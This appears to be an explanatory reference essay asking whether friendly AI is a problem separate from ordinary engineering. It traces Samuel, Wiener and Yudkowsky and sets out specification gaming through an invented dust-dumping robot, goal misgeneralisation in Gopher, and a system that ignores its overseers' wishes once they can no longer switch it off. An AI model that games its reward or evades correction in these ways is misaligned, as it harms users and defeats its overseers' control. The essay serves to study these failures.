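# Is there a separate friendly AI problem if machines only do what they are designed to do?

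## Friendly AI and the argument that it is not a separate problem

Friendly AI is advanced artificial intelligence whose actions are reliably good for people. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) for the research problem of making sure that a machine that can make and carry out plans in the real world benefits people and does not harm them. The Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the book-length work.

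Some critics argue that making AI friendly is not a separate problem, because a machine does what its designers built it to do. In their view, a machine powerful enough to be dangerous must already work, and a machine that works does what people wanted from it. Arthur Samuel, a pioneer of game-playing programs, made an early version of this argument in 1960, and the critic Alexander Kruel later expanded it into a longer series of steps.

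### What "friendly" means, and how it relates to "aligned"

Yudkowsky defined an AI as friendly if it acts in ways that a human would roughly call friendly, whatever goes on inside it. He expressly did not require it to copy the human instinct for friendship. He expected the objection that nobody can define "friendly", and replied that programmers can still work towards a rough target. If nearly everyone on Earth agrees that an AI that wipes out the human species has done something bad, he argued, programmers have at least one definite thing to aim at.

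He also gave "Friendly AI" three senses: the field of study, an AI designed to be friendly, and an AI that is in fact friendly at the moment. The dispute is about whether an AI can be friendly in the second sense but not the third. If the critics are right, this could never happen with a really powerful machine.

Most researchers now say "alignment" instead of "friendly AI". In December 2014 MIRI released "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", a research agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, and announced it in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). According to the extract in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda [link]*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They divided the work into three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the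 goals people give it, specifying beneficial goals formally, and ensuring that the agent cooperates while its programmers correct the inevitable mistakes in a first version. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *[Resolved] Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, mentions an earlier, little-cited 2002 conference paper on "value alignment", but traces nearly all present-day use of the term at least partly to MIRI.

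"Aligned" and "friendly" do not mean quite the same thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, defines alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The definition leaves open whether these are the developer's, the user's or those of society as a whole. A system that faithfully helps a poisoner is aligned with its user, but nobody would call it friendly.

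*AI Alignment is a dangerously overloaded term*, another forum post, describes a further ambiguity: people confuse "aimability", which is getting an AI to pursue a chosen goal at all, with "goalcraft", which is choosing a good goal. The post reports informal Twitter polls by its author, in which people split fairly evenly over which of the two "alignment" meant. The critics' argument is almost entirely about aimability, since it assumes that designers want good things.

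A *final goal* is one that a system pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else (Yudkowsky's word was "supergoal"). A *superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain, including general wisdom and social skills. This is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* adopts. A *seed AI* is a first system, written by people, that improves itself into a much more capable one. In *training*, a model learns from data as software repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical weights in response to examples, whereas in hand-written code a programmer spells out the rules.

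### The argument in four lines

In its simplest form the no-separate-problem argument runs as follows.

1. A machine does only what its designers designed it to do.
2. Designers intend their machines to be safe and useful.
3. A machine that fails its design is a defective machine.
4. A defective machine is not intelligent enough to be a grave danger.

It follows that a machine that works is safe and useful, and one that does not work is too stupid to be much of a threat, so a specialist in friendliness has nothing to do in either case.

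The claim that designers mean well is the easiest to attack, because people build weapons and some would build a malicious AI if they could. But the argument is about accidents, and Yudkowsky was mostly worried about accidents too, so it is fair to grant the claim.

The claim that a defective machine cannot be a grave danger is false of machines in general, since a faulty reactor or bridge can kill many people. It has to be limited to the danger that comes from intelligence, that of a machine that outplans the people trying to stop it. This narrower claim is appealing because faults usually reduce what a machine can do. A fault that makes a toaster oven burn bread does not also make the oven cunning. Yudkowsky himself remarked that a toaster oven does not know it is a toaster oven and will set fire to bread as blindly as it toasts it.

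Believers in a separate friendly AI problem accept much of the claim that a machine does only what it was designed to do. Neither side's argument depends on a machine rebelling against its own code. When asked whether AIs would decide to serve their own goals instead of humanity's, Yudkowsky asked where such goals would come from. He argued that human drives such as selfishness are complicated products of evolution and will not appear in source code by themselves. MIRI likewise holds that a superintelligent machine will decide by the mechanisms its designers gave it, not by the hopes they had while programming those mechanisms.

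It is also hard to see how a machine could ever fail its design if it does only what its designers designed it to do. The word "design" seems to mean the code in one line and what the designers hoped for in another.

### From intention to behaviour

The path from what designers want to what a machine does has four stages. The *intention* is what the designers want the system to achieve, much of which they never state. The *stated objective* is the goal, reward or specification they write down. The *program as built* is the code or trained network that produces the behaviour. The *behaviour* is what the system then does.

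The thermostat that Yudkowsky uses to introduce goal-directed systems involves an intention, a stated objective, a program and a behaviour. Suppose an engineer's intention is to keep the people in a house comfortable. The stated objective, in her specification, is to hold the temperature at 73 degrees Fahrenheit. The program as built has two rules: turn on the heat at 72 and the air conditioning at 74. As Yudkowsky points out, the number 73 may not appear in the program. The behaviour is what the furnace and the air conditioner do on a given day.

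Each link can break without the others. If the sensor hangs in a sunny hall, the hall can stay at 73 while a baby's room at the back of the house sinks to 60. The break there is between intention and stated objective, because the engineer cared about the people in the house but specified only a temperature. If she types 27 where she meant 72, the pipes freeze, and the break is between the stated objective and the program as built. Even if the code is correct, the house may still climb past 75 in a heatwave because the air conditioner is too weak, which is Yudkowsky's example of a thermostat that falls short of its "goal".

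Some of these breaks now have names. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "goal misspecification" for cases where the specified objective is only an imperfect proxy for what the developer intended, as with the thermostat in the sunny hall. "Goal misgeneralisation" is a training failure in which the system learns a goal that fits its training data but applies it wrongly to new data. The fault is in the program as built, even though no one has mistyped anything. "Malfunction" is broader and covers any failure to operate as the developer or user intended that leads to harmful or incorrect results. To identify a malfunction in this sense, we compare behaviour directly with intention, without considering the stages between them.

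By that standard the thermostat in the sunny hall is malfunctioning, though a repairman would find nothing wrong with it. The line about defective machines can be made true, more or less by definition, if "defective" means only that the designers did not get what they wanted. But then the next line becomes much harder to believe, because this sort of defect doesn't make the machine any less capable. The badly placed thermostat holds 73 degrees as well as a well placed one, and a better thermostat in the same spot would leave the baby just as cold.

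A critic can answer that thermostats are not intelligent, and that an intelligent heating system would notice the baby. It very likely would, but the thermostat example does not show whether noticing the baby would lead the system to heat the room.

### Two conclusions that people run together

Critics who accept the four lines tend to draw two conclusions from them without marking the difference.

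The bolder conclusion is that the friendly AI problem is incoherent. On this view, a superintelligence that does not do what its designers wanted is impossible, much as a champion chess program that cannot find a legal move is impossible. The more modest conclusion is that the problem is real but is only ordinary engineering. AI systems might do harm, as bridges and aircraft do, but their builders will prevent it by careful specification, testing and repair, and will no more need a separate discipline of friendliness than bridge builders have.

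The charge of incoherence and the ordinary-engineering view call for different evidence. The charge of incoherence is right only if a defective machine, by definition, cannot be intelligent enough to be a grave danger. One coherent description of a highly capable system that harms people against its designers' wishes is enough to refute it. The ordinary-engineering view is compatible with any number of such cases, provided that competent engineers will catch them, so refuting it requires showing that the usual methods fall short. The practical advice also differs, since an incoherent problem deserves no effort and an engineering problem deserves a good deal.

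Yudkowsky treated friendliness as an engineering problem and took his standard of caution from engineering. He wrote that a cautious financial planner for a toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it in fifteen-ton trucks. He departed from ordinary practice by supposing that the builders would get no second try. A forecaster might assume that someone can shut down the first version of an AI if it goes wrong, but he thought the designer should assume that the first version to surpass human ability must contain no error that people cannot later undo.

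Bridge builders learned much of what they know from bridges that fell down. If developers of advanced AI can learn from their failures in the same way, the ordinary-engineering view looks strong. Yudkowsky assumed they could not, partly as a safety margin and partly because he thought it likely that a seed AI would become superintelligent within weeks or even hours. A reader who expects slower progress has less reason to share his conclusion.

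### Two tests for a distinct problem

Whether friendliness is a separate problem seems to depend on two questions: whether a highly capable system could still be unfriendly, and whether the work of making a system capable would leave the work of making it friendly undone.

The critics think that friendliness in an advanced AI is like accuracy in a pocket calculator. A calculator that returns wrong sums is a bad calculator, and an engineer who makes it good at arithmetic also makes it accurate, with no separate work. Those who disagree think friendliness is like the brakes on a car. A very fast car can lack brakes, and improving the engine will not add them.

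It is easier to show that a capable but unfriendly system is possible than to show that anyone would build one. The possibility alone refutes the charge of incoherence, but developers might be unable to make a system more useful without correcting its misbehaviour along the way. Unless ordinary work on capability leaves some of the work on friendliness undone, friendliness is not a distinct problem in a sense that should affect what anyone does. Even then, the remaining work might be routine, just as designing a car's brakes is separate from designing its engine but is still ordinary engineering.

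MIRI illustrates the possibility of unfriendly AI with a thought experiment about a superintelligence programmed to maximise human happiness. The machine might find it easier to rewire people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build a world that suits people as they are. The example shows at most that such an outcome can be described without obvious contradiction. Critics deny even that, arguing that a machine that understood people so well would also understand that this was not what they had asked for.

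Yudkowsky divided the remaining work into three parts. Friendship *content* means getting particular decisions right, *acquisition* means building an AI that can learn what friendliness is, and *structure* means building an AI that wants to learn it. He conceded that content and acquisition resemble other problems in AI, and held that only structure is unique to Friendly AI. He thought acquisition was probably a harder architectural problem than structure, but researchers have to solve the general problem of learning anyway before they can build a machine intelligent enough to need friendliness.

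He thought that structure would remain because of how he expected goals to work. The kind of system he described starts from its final goals. It predicts which states of the world lead to them, and those states become desirable as means. It then predicts which actions lead to those states and takes the action that scores highest. Everything it learns affects its choices through these predictions. A brilliant heating system whose only final goal is 73 degrees in the hall might learn that the parents care far more about their baby than about the hall. That fact alone gives it no reason to warm the baby's room. It would have a reason if it predicted that the parents would unplug it for letting the baby get cold, but it would lose that reason once they could no longer unplug it.

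If this view is right, a machine can know exactly what its designers meant and still act on the goals they actually built into it. Yudkowsky reached the view in 2001 by reasoning abstractly about goal systems, with no machine of the relevant kind to test it on. The view also assumes that a system's final goals stay fixed unless something in its design leads it to revise them. A critic who thinks real intelligence includes the capacity to reconsider one's goals will not accept that assumption.

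## Samuel, Wiener and the claim that nothing comes out that was not put in

The claim that a machine does only what people designed it to do is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace translated an article on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but not built, and added her own *Notes by the Translator*. In Note G, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints in full, she warned against exaggerating what the Engine could do. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could "do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

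Lovelace was writing about whether the Engine could discover new mathematics, not about danger. In the longer extract in Libarynth's *the analytical engine*, she says its job is to help people use what they already know. Her remark also works as a general rule about machines, but an ambiguous one. "Know how to order" may mean that we know the result we are ordering, or only that we know how to write orders that will produce a result. For example, anyone who can do long division knows how to order a machine to find the thousandth decimal place of 1/97, even though few people know what that digit is.

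Alan Turing, a British mathematician and pioneer of computer science, answered her in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He considered a version of her objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise, and replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do. He thought the objection wrongly assumed that a person who has a fact in mind has all its consequences in mind at once. Even someone who wrote every line of a program may not foresee what it will do.

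Turing also proposed that programmers might write something simpler, like a child's mind, and teach it, instead of writing out an adult mind in full. He said the teacher of such a machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, although he might still predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, a programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every step. Turing thought learning machines made Lovelace's rule look strange.

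### The program that beat its author

Arthur Samuel of IBM built a machine of roughly this kind to play checkers. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program after only eight or ten hours of playing time.

The program looked ahead much as a human player does, considering each move, the opponent's possible replies and its own answers to them. It could not look ahead to the end. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article for the magazine *Fortune*, put the number of choices in a game at 10<sup>40</sup>, more than the fastest computer could ever go through. So the program stopped after some number of moves and estimated how good the resulting position was. To make the estimate it measured several features of the board, multiplied each by a weight and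 added up the results. With only two features, the sum might look like this:

score = *w*₁ × (lead in pieces) + *w*₂ × (lead in available moves)

Suppose a move would win one piece but leave the program with four fewer available moves. If *w*₁ is 10 and *w*₂ is 1, the move raises the score by 6. If *w*₁ is only 3, the same move lowers the score by 1. The weights therefore largely determine how the program plays, and Samuel did not supply them. He gave it the rules, what he called a "sense of direction", and a list of features that people thought had something to do with winning. He described the list as redundant and incomplete, and he did not know the right weights or even which of them should be negative. The program learned them by playing against a fixed copy of itself and adjusting them as it went.

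Samuel also tried a simpler method, rote learning. The program recorded positions that came up in play and the results of analysing them. When a later search stopped at one of these positions, the program could look up the old result instead of making a new estimate, so it in effect searched further ahead.

This is awkward for Lovelace on one reading of her rule. Samuel knew how to order the machine to look for winning moves, but not how to order the moves themselves, or he would have played them. Her rule survives if "know how to order" includes ordering a search, but then we can predict very little from it about what will come out.

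### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He drew a much more worrying lesson from game-playing programs. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* on 6 May, Wiener (1960) began by attacking the belief, which he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He said people often concluded from this that a machine must remain subject to its makers, who could interfere with it or change its policy at any time.

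Wiener thought machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and he cited Samuel's checkers program as an example. In his view, a program that beats its programmer is no longer under that person's completely effective control. This is a loose use of "control", since Samuel could switch the machine off whenever he liked, but he could no longer foresee what it would play.

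Wiener's argument about speed is better. He conceded that people may eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they can build, but they may do so only long after it has finished its task, when criticism is useless. A driver who reacts too slowly can hit a wall even though the brakes work. Wiener also compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he receives no signals about his body's position. An operator with a working off switch can be equally helpless if he does not learn in time that he ought to use it.

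Wiener's most serious case was nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Enough real nuclear wars to train such a machine would probably wipe out humanity first, so its makers would have to train it on war games and write rules for who wins. If those rules did not match what the country actually wanted, Wiener warned, the machine might well find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" but sacrificed national survival. This was less fanciful in 1960 than it may sound, because missiles left so little time to decide. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, recounts that a president who sent bombers had two or three hours before they passed the point of no return, while the decision to fire missiles had to come within minutes and nobody could call them back.

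Wiener also took examples from stories. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy makes a broom carry water while his master is away, and he is about to drown when the master returns. Wiener added that if the boy had needed to search his master's library for the spell to stop the broom, he might have drowned before he found it. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. Wiener also gave a business example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner could go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

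The broom and the factory both do what they were told to do. Wiener concluded that if a machine will be too fast for us to correct once it is running, we need to check beforehand whether "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". *TASRA* (2023), a classification of the ways AI could harm society, identifies the difficulty of correcting a running machine as the source of the risk Wiener saw. People who quote Wiener's sentence tend to leave out this condition. It matters because a factory owner who counts his stock every Friday can tolerate a badly stated purpose, since he will notice the bottles and change the order.

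Wiener also makes a different and weaker argument in the article. He wrote that we want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters. He thought that improvements in machines would bring a similar reversal closer. But such a slave had purposes of his own before anyone bought him, while the broom has none. Wiener does not explain in the article how a machine would acquire purposes like the slave's, and his examples of the war game and the bottle factory do not require the machine to have any.

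### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denied that a machine is a genie, works by magic or has a will. He also reaffirmed the saying that Wiener had attacked, "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except in infrequent cases of malfunctioning. He said the intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions that follow from them by rules the programmer also specified. Anyone who believed otherwise, he said, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

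The checkers program shows what Samuel meant by a subsidiary intention. Suppose it gives up a piece now in order to take two later. Samuel never told it to make that sacrifice, and it may have surprised him, but the sacrifice follows from the aim of winning, which he supplied, and the search procedure he wrote. There was no sign that the program had any aim except a good position at checkers. This is a good answer to the argument about slaves, because it shows that a machine can be original, finding moves its programmer would never have found, without having any purpose that did not come from him.

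Samuel's argument is a poor answer to Wiener's bottle factory example. The factory's owner specified maximum productivity in advance, and each extra shift follows from that goal by the rules. In the war game, sacrificing the country is a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense, since the machine derives it from the rules for victory that its programmers wrote down. The exception for malfunctions doesn't help him either, because nothing in the factory or the war machine has broken. Samuel's account of where a machine's intentions come from is consistent with all of Wiener's disasters, and it rules out only a disaster in which the machine wills something for itself.

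Samuel reached a more comforting conclusion because he treated what the programmer specifies as always being what the programmer intends. When the two differ, it is still true that nothing comes out that was not put in, but this is not reassuring, because the machine does what the programmer specified even if the programmer intended something else.

Samuel's choice between magic and a mechanical humanity does not close this gap either. Burck reports that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two leading AI researchers of the time, accepted that people are exactly as determinate as computers, with genes as their first program. If they were right, people would lack a will in Samuel's sense, but some would be just as dangerous as before.

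Wiener himself had often said that machines do what people tell them. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes an article he drafted for *The New York Times* in 1949, in which he predicted that machines would do what we ask and "not what we ought to ask them to do". In the early 1950s he wrote that the dangers of the machine were not those of an independent will, "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". The second passage appears in Samuel's (1981) comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, and Samuel agreed with it. But Wiener was not wholly consistent. In an extract from the 1949 draft in Vice, he warned that every degree of independence we give a learning machine is a degree of possible defiance of our wishes. Samuel had some reason to think that Wiener believed machines could rebel.

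### Understanding, speed and control

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field neither a myth nor a threat to man. By 1964, when Burck described Samuel's views, the checkers program was consistently beating him. Samuel expected programs to modify their own rules, and even the ways in which they modified them. He also expected one machine to design and build another more powerful than itself. But he thought no machine would do any of this until a person had shown it how, which would require people to understand more than they did already. He therefore expected human control to grow along with the machines' abilities.

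Samuel's own program is evidence against the last step. He understood the learning procedure thoroughly but did not know beforehand what weights it would produce. As Turing had pointed out, a teacher can know how to teach a machine without knowing what is going on inside it. This hardly mattered for Samuel, because his list of weights was short enough to print out and read, but a learning machine could have far too many weights for anyone to read.

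Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception to his view, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of its makers. Researchers were already experimenting with devices whose connections grew stronger after successful responses, and Burck mentions the Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had built at Cornell. Samuel guessed that building a reasonable copy of the brain this way was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. He was probably right about that, but adjustable connections turned out to be useful without copying the brain, and developers now train very large networks of them.

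Samuel also conceded more to Wiener than he seems to have noticed. He told Burck that the program beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds an analysis that would take a man years. He meant this to be deflating, since it showed that the machine had no insight unavailable to human beings. But Wiener's point about speed was that if a machine makes a decision in seconds and people need years to check it, nobody will check it before the machine acts.

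### What the two men disagreed about

Checkers could not have settled the dispute, because in checkers the stated aim and the real aim are the same. Samuel wanted a program that won games, the rules define winning completely, and a winning program could not harm anything else he cared about.

The program did have a small mismatch of another kind. Wiener noted that checkers machines were clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent, because they kept to the same strategy when the board was nearly empty and the real problem had become one of manoeuvre. The score no longer quite rewarded the moves that won the game. This made the program play worse, so any programmer who wanted wins had a reason to find the mismatch and correct it. The no-separate-problem argument relies on this pattern, in which a wrong aim leads to visibly bad play. But in Wiener's war game, a policy that wins on points and destroys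 the country scores very well on every test its makers thought to set, and a more skilful machine would find that policy sooner.

Burck defended Samuel's optimism without relying on any claim about wills. David Johnson and Arthur Kobler had complained that a computer might plot a highway's route from physical factors alone, without accounting for the ugliness it would create. Burck replied that computers force people to formulate their problems so thoroughly that they can hardly miss the shortcomings of their programs, and that a business which trusted its machines blindly would lose out to smarter competitors. This is an early form of the ordinary-engineering view. It is fairly convincing for highways and bottles, where mistakes show up gradually and someone bears the loss, but much less so for missiles.

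Neither man had a relevant real case. Wiener relied on stories and a hypothetical war, and Samuel on a program that played a board game. Looking back in 1981, Samuel judged that Wiener's fears had been largely unjustified and accused those who shared them of "flaying the computer for man's failings". His judgment was reasonable for the previous twenty years of computing, although people could stop and correct most computers of that period. Wiener could have accepted the point about blame, because he had never blamed the factory in his example for the bottles it made.

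Samuel and Wiener agreed that a machine without faults carries out its instructions. Samuel inferred that its results would be what its programmer intended, or would at least follow from what the programmer intended. Wiener thought the machine would carry out its instructions just as exactly when they left out something the programmer cared about, and that if the machine was fast enough, the programmer would notice the omission too late to correct it.

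## Three meanings of "what it was designed to do"

Samuel shifted from what a programmer specifies to what the programmer intends without saying so, and the phrase "designed to do" makes the shift easy to miss. When people say that a machine did what it was designed to do, they may mean that it followed its program as built, that it met its stated objective, or that it did what its designers intended. All three are usually true at once of a pocket calculator, so nobody has to choose between them.

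If "what it was designed to do" means following its program, then every working computer does what it was designed to do. A payroll program with a misplaced decimal point follows its code exactly when it pays a clerk ten times her salary. Safe and unsafe machines both follow their programs, so we can't tell whether a machine is safe from the fact that it follows its program.

If "what it was designed to do" means what the designers intended, a machine that does it is about as safe as anyone could ask, provided the designers mean well, because it does everything they want, including what they never thought to mention. But the claim that machines only do what they are designed to do is then often false, because programs often don't do what their programmers intended. If the phrase means the stated objective, the claim falls somewhere in between. A machine may not meet that objective, and meeting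 it makes the machine safe only if the designers left out nothing important.

The no-separate-problem argument sounds convincing because each of its steps is plausible on some reading:

1. The machine will do what its designers designed it to do (it will follow the program they wrote).
2. What its designers designed it to do is safe and useful (the result they intend is safe and useful).
3. So the machine will do something safe and useful.

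This argument equivocates on "what it was designed to do", and its conclusion follows only if the phrase means the same thing in both premises. If both premises are about the program, the second assumes that the program is safe, which is the point in dispute. If both are about the designers' intention, the first assumes that they succeeded. Similarly, a letter contains exactly the words its writer put in it, but it may not contain the apology he meant to make.

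### Yudkowsky's ghost

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Ghosts in the Machine* discussed a likely source of this confusion. He thought people imagine programming an AI as giving instructions to a little ghost inside the machine, which reviews them and decides whether it likes them. Some people expect the ghost to rebel and remove any constraints on it. Yudkowsky's usual answer to them was that such a decision would have to come from the code.

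Other people expect the ghost to be helpful. Yudkowsky illustrated this with stories about beginners from a website called Computer Stupidities. In one, a student asked why his program kept printing zeros. The program took the numbers and prices of apples and carrots, printed the totals, and only then calculated them. When another programmer explained this, the student replied that the right solution was logical and "the computer should reorder the instructions the right way."

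Suppose a shopper buys 3 apples at $2 each and 4 carrots at $1 each. The student wants the program to print 6, 4 and 10, but it prints 0, 0 and 0. Moving the printing to the end would change the output only to 6, 4 and 0, because the program also adds the two subtotals before calculating them. A person who read the program as a shopping sum might correct both mistakes without noticing that there were two, but the computer only carries out the lines in order.

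Yudkowsky concluded that no ghost reads the instructions, because "The program is the AI." He agreed with Samuel that whatever a machine does follows from its code. Samuel had inferred from this that a machine has no purposes except those its programmer gave it. Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion, that something obvious to the programmer will not affect the machine's decisions unless the code, or something the code allows it to learn, brings it in. For example, it is obvious to us that a machine told to cure cancer should not do it by killing everyone who might get cancer, but on his view this will not influence the machine until someone builds it in.

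He did not think that programmers must write out every decision. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, played far better than its programmers could, but its moves still followed from their code. He also rejected the idea that a Friendly AI would be a selfish AI held back by a conscience module. If programmers build the conscience, he argued, the conscience *is* the AI. He therefore agreed with the critics that a machine will not stop following its program, and rejected only their assumption that it will fill the gaps in that program kindly.

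A critic could fairly reply that this is out of date, since a current language model would very likely spot and correct both of the student's mistakes. But the ability to work out what an instruction was meant to say is also something people had to build, and we can ask whether it works as they intended. An instruction to "do what I mean" moves the problem to the part of the system that works out what we mean and acts on it. The essay shows that computers lack this ability unless someone builds it, but Yudkowsky mostly asserted that building it is hard, and the essay does not show it.

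### Whether software can malfunction

Samuel had made an exception for infrequent malfunctions, but some philosophers of technology think that hardly anything in software counts as a malfunction. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) distinguish two ways a manufactured thing can go wrong. It *dysfunctions* if it does its job less reliably or less well than we can justifiably expect of things of its type, like a cracked windscreen wiper that leaves streaks. It *misfunctions* if it can do its job but also has a harmful side effect that a comparable product could avoid. Their example is a film camera that takes good pictures but overheats and may burn the photographer.

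A wiper dysfunctions when it works less well than other wipers. Copies of a program don't wear out, and they all share one design, so no copy can be worse than the rest unless the hardware is at fault. Suppose a programmer means to multiply two numbers but writes a program that adds them. Given 3 and 5, every copy will return 8 instead of 15. Floridi and colleagues hold that the designer made a mistake but the program is not malfunctioning, because it correctly computes a sum. They conclude that a piece of software "will always satisfy its design."

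They use "design" to mean what the programmer actually wrote, not what she hoped for. If they are right, all software does what it was designed to do, however bad it is. But this weakens the argument that there is no separate friendly AI problem, because that argument also relies on a claim about defective machines. If software never departs from its design, no AI program is defective in this sense, and we can infer nothing about how intelligent a badly behaved one might be.

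Another of their cases seems to me closer to the worry about friendliness. A manufacturer sold a gas range without an adequate heat shield under the oven. It cooked food properly but scorched the kitchen floor. Floridi and colleagues prefer to treat "don't scorch the floor" as a constraint on how an oven does its job, rather than as part of the job. One could instead say that an oven's function is to cook food without damaging the house, so this one was failing at its job. They reply that nobody could ever finish such a description, because there is no limit to the harms an oven might do.

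In this sense, a machine can do its job perfectly and still be unsafe. The critic may prefer a wider notion of function that includes all the constraints, and engineers sometimes talk that way. Then a machine that works is safe by definition, but to know that it works we would need to check it against every constraint, including those nobody has written down.

De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reject the view that every software failure is either a hardware fault or a design error. They say this view assumes that software is a self-contained unit through which an engineer completely controls a machine. They argue that software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and that many other people's activities affect how a program runs, so its performance may get worse without any hardware failure or design error. In a note on the paper,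 de Haas (2025) adds that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed or who could have anticipated it.

They are probably right about software as people now make and run it. But neither side of this dispute helps the critic. If software cannot malfunction, every program does only what it was designed to do, including the dangerous ones. If it can, a machine may depart even from what its programmers wrote, though they made no mistake.

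### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

AI researchers have drawn much the same distinctions under other names. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance in the first post on DeepMind's safety research blog, which Vika (2018) announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. Under specification, they distinguished between a system's *ideal*, *design* and *revealed* specifications.

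Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain the three meanings with a robot that carries a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer really wants, which is for the robot to move the mug within a certain time without breaking anything. The design specification is what she puts into the system, perhaps a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot does in use. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, call these "wishes", "blueprint" and "behaviour".

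The ideal specification is what this reference calls the intention. The design specification is only roughly the stated objective, because some researchers use "specification" more broadly. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), for example, includes the training algorithm and the environment in which a system acts. This scheme has no separate name for the program as built, which comes between the design specification and the revealed one. Since people infer the revealed specification from a system's behaviour, every system trivially satisfies its own revealed specification, just as every computer trivially follows its program.

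As with the thermostat, a designer may ask for the wrong thing, or ask for the right thing and get something else. Shah and colleagues give an example of the second case. They gave Gopher, a large language model, ten sample dialogues in which the model had to get the values of two unknowns from a user and then evaluate an expression. The prompt also included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher responded with a question about the value of 6. The instruction was correct and Gopher could do the arithmetic, but it had learned to produce at least one question before answering.

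None of this was new to safety engineers. When the blog came up in a thread called *AI and safety* on one of their mailing lists in November 2018, Rob Alexander of the University of York remarked that the discrepancy between ideal and revealed specifications was not restricted to machine learning, or even to software, and that machine learning only provided new ways to produce it. His remark gives some support to the ordinary-engineering view, since engineers are unlikely to have overlooked a problem they recognised at once.

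### A cleaning robot that scores too well

An invented example shows how much the three meanings can differ. Suppose a company builds a robot to keep a room clean and gives it 1 point for each unit of dust it collects. The room contains 10 units of dust. In one step, the robot can either pick up one unit or empty its bin onto the floor. Each run lasts 100 steps.

A robot that cleans honestly collects the 10 units in ten steps and then stops. It earns 10 points, and the floor stays clean for the rest of the run.

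A robot that collects all the dust, tips it out and collects it again does much better. After the first ten steps, each round of tipping out and collecting takes 11 steps and earns another 10 points. There is time for eight full rounds, with two steps left over to tip the bin out once more and pick up one unit:

points: 10 + (8 × 10) + 1 = 91

steps: 10 + (8 × 11) + 2 = 100

When the run ends, 9 units of dust are on the floor. No plan can earn more than 91 points, because a robot that empties its bin eight times or fewer can collect at most 90 units, and one that empties it nine times or more has at most 91 steps left for collecting.

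If "what it was designed to do" means following its program, both robots do it, since each robot's behaviour comes from its program. If it means meeting the stated objective, the dumping robot does so as well as any robot could, while the honest one earns about a ninth of the available points. If it means doing what the designers intended, only the honest robot does it. DeepMind calls the dumping robot's kind of behaviour "specification gaming", another name for reward hacking.

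The dumping robot is also the better planner. A robot that never discovered it could tip out its bin would clean the floor and stop, as the company wanted. Making the robot better at finding high-scoring plans makes the room dirtier, so at least in this case, failing to do what the designers intended doesn't show that the robot is stupid.

The example proves only that such a case is possible, and its flaw is easy to see and repair. If the company takes away a point for each unit the robot tips out, the dumping plan earns 91 − 90 = 1 point and honest cleaning still earns 10. The company could also leave the scoring alone and fit a bin that only a person can open. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that an incomplete specification is not automatically unsafe, because the danger depends on the task, the surroundings and the actions open to the system. We have to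 ask whether a system that pursues the specified criterion could choose behaviour that the designers meant to rule out.

### What engineers mean by the phrase

The critic's best reply is that engineers normally use "designed to do" to mean what they intended, not in the weak sense in which every computer qualifies. If a bridge falls down because someone copied a wrong figure into the drawings, no engineer says that it did what it was designed to do. Engineers also test whether a system does what they intended. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the classic procedure, in which engineers specify the properties they want, validate that these properties are desirable, build the system, and verify that it meets the specification. Validation checks for the cleaning robot's problem, which is a mismatch between what was specified and what was wanted.

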